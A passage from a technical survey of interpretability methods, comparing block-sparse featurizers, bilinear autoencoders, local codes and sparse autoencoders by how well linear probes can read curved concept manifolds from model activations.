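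The block code's drawback for linear readability is that, in the basic version, a block's entries are linear functions of the activation while the block stays active. If a block stays active all the way around a flat circle, a linear probe on it can recover cos θ and sin θ but has an R² of 0 for sin 3θ, just like a probe on the activation. In the proposed test, such a code could outperform the raw activation when the sentences vary, because it removes interference, but not when the sentence is fixed.

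The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image model, illustrate the difference. Individual neurons and SAE atoms each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, while one block stays active for all of them. Fel and colleagues split the block's output into waves and found that those with one, two and three cycles per full rotation account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. A linear probe can read all three waves from the block, which gathers them in one place, but only because the model had already stored them in the activation.

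*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a harder test with 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions. The curved manifolds need at least two dimensions each, so the subspaces have to overlap. Blocks recovered the manifolds with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single SAE atoms. Grouping the atoms after training raised the SAE's score to 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 0.59 and the blocks stayed at 0.77.

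Some manifolds were still split between two blocks, which usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of the same manifold rather than different stretches of it, as in tiling. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and with twice as many active blocks as concepts, every manifold was split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlap too much with one already chosen. If two blocks overlap heavily, the rule permanently excludes the one that has won less often. With this rule, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram could not train a dictionary with blocks of different sizes, because larger blocks won the competition too often, and correcting for size favored the smallest.

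Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial data and image models. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that block sparsity is unlikely to suit every domain. Language models may contain more discrete concepts, for which a block of three dimensions would be wasteful.

### Quadratic units

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the threshold in each unit with a product:

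fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x),

where lⱼ and rⱼ are learned vectors. The autoencoder reconstructs all pairwise products of the activation's coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions there are about a million products, but the squared error depends only on inner products that the training code can compute without listing them all. The computation still grows with the square of the number of units.

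A linear probe on these units computes a quadratic function of the activation. On a flat circle centred at the origin, it can read cos 2θ exactly but not cos θ or sin 3θ, because opposite points have the same products. If the circle is off-centre, products with the constant offset can make cos θ readable too. If the activation stores waves with up to n cycles per turn, their products contain waves with up to 2n. A quadratic code can therefore extend the range of frequencies a probe can read from a curve that the model has already bent, but it cannot reach any desired frequency, as adding anchors can.

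Bilinear units have an advantage for functions of two concepts. A probe on separate local groups cannot read the product sin θ₁ sin θ₂ at all, but a single bilinear unit can compute it, with lⱼ reading the first sine and rⱼ the second.

Dooms and Gauderis mainly wanted units that they could analyse without running data through the model. Any weighted sum of the units is again a quadratic function, and its coefficients show which subspace it depends on. They used this to find candidate manifolds from the weights alone in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and then projected activations onto them. Roughly half of about 50 candidates showed some nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Training the basic version took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Versions trained from different random starts computed nearly the same overall reconstruction,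 with a similarity above 99%, although their individual units may not have matched. The units never switch off completely, so the codes are only approximately sparse. Their accuracy is difficult to compare with that of SAEs because the two reconstruct different things.

### Local codes and separate concepts

A code's units need narrow responses for the code to be local on each manifold, and they must respond only to their own manifold for it to represent sums of concepts. Each of these designs meets one requirement better than the other.

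| Design | Local on each manifold | Separates added manifolds | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Deep Simplex and SpaDE | Yes | No | Linear readability when one concept varies |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Yes, with a slope in each region | No | Linear readability within regions, and steering towards them |
| Block-sparse featurizer | No | Yes | Recovering a manifold as one object |
| Bilinear autoencoder | No | Partly | Finding manifolds from weights, and reading pairwise products |
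| Ordinary SAE | Partly | Partly | Finding concepts with their own directions |

The methods in the first two rows, SpaDE and the MFA, serve linear readability, though they were designed mostly to find clusters and interpretable regions. Their low reconstruction scores on Llama are a serious obstacle. Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations by rounding them, and found that image classification barely got worse until the variance preserved fell below about 80%. SpaDE and the MFA preserve much less than that. This threshold is only a rough guide, since it could differ for another model or kind of error, but a probe on either code is likely to miss concepts that a probe on the activation can detect.

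Separate steps could meet the two demands. A block-sparse featurizer could first isolate the part of the activation that belongs to each concept, and a local code could then describe the position within each block. With blocks of about three dimensions, a few dozen anchors would cover a typical curve, and each block's weights would be summed separately. Dividing each block's vector by its length before choosing the anchors would keep a weak concept from looking like a different position. This is close to the grouped dictionary of points that Bhalla and colleagues suggested.

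Nobody has shown that this works on a language model. If a manifold is divided between two blocks, neither block's local code would describe the whole position, and linear probes still couldn't read functions of two concepts. For a single known target, fitting a small nonlinear probe to the block's three coordinates would be simpler. The local code's extra entries are justified mainly when many different linear probes have to share it.
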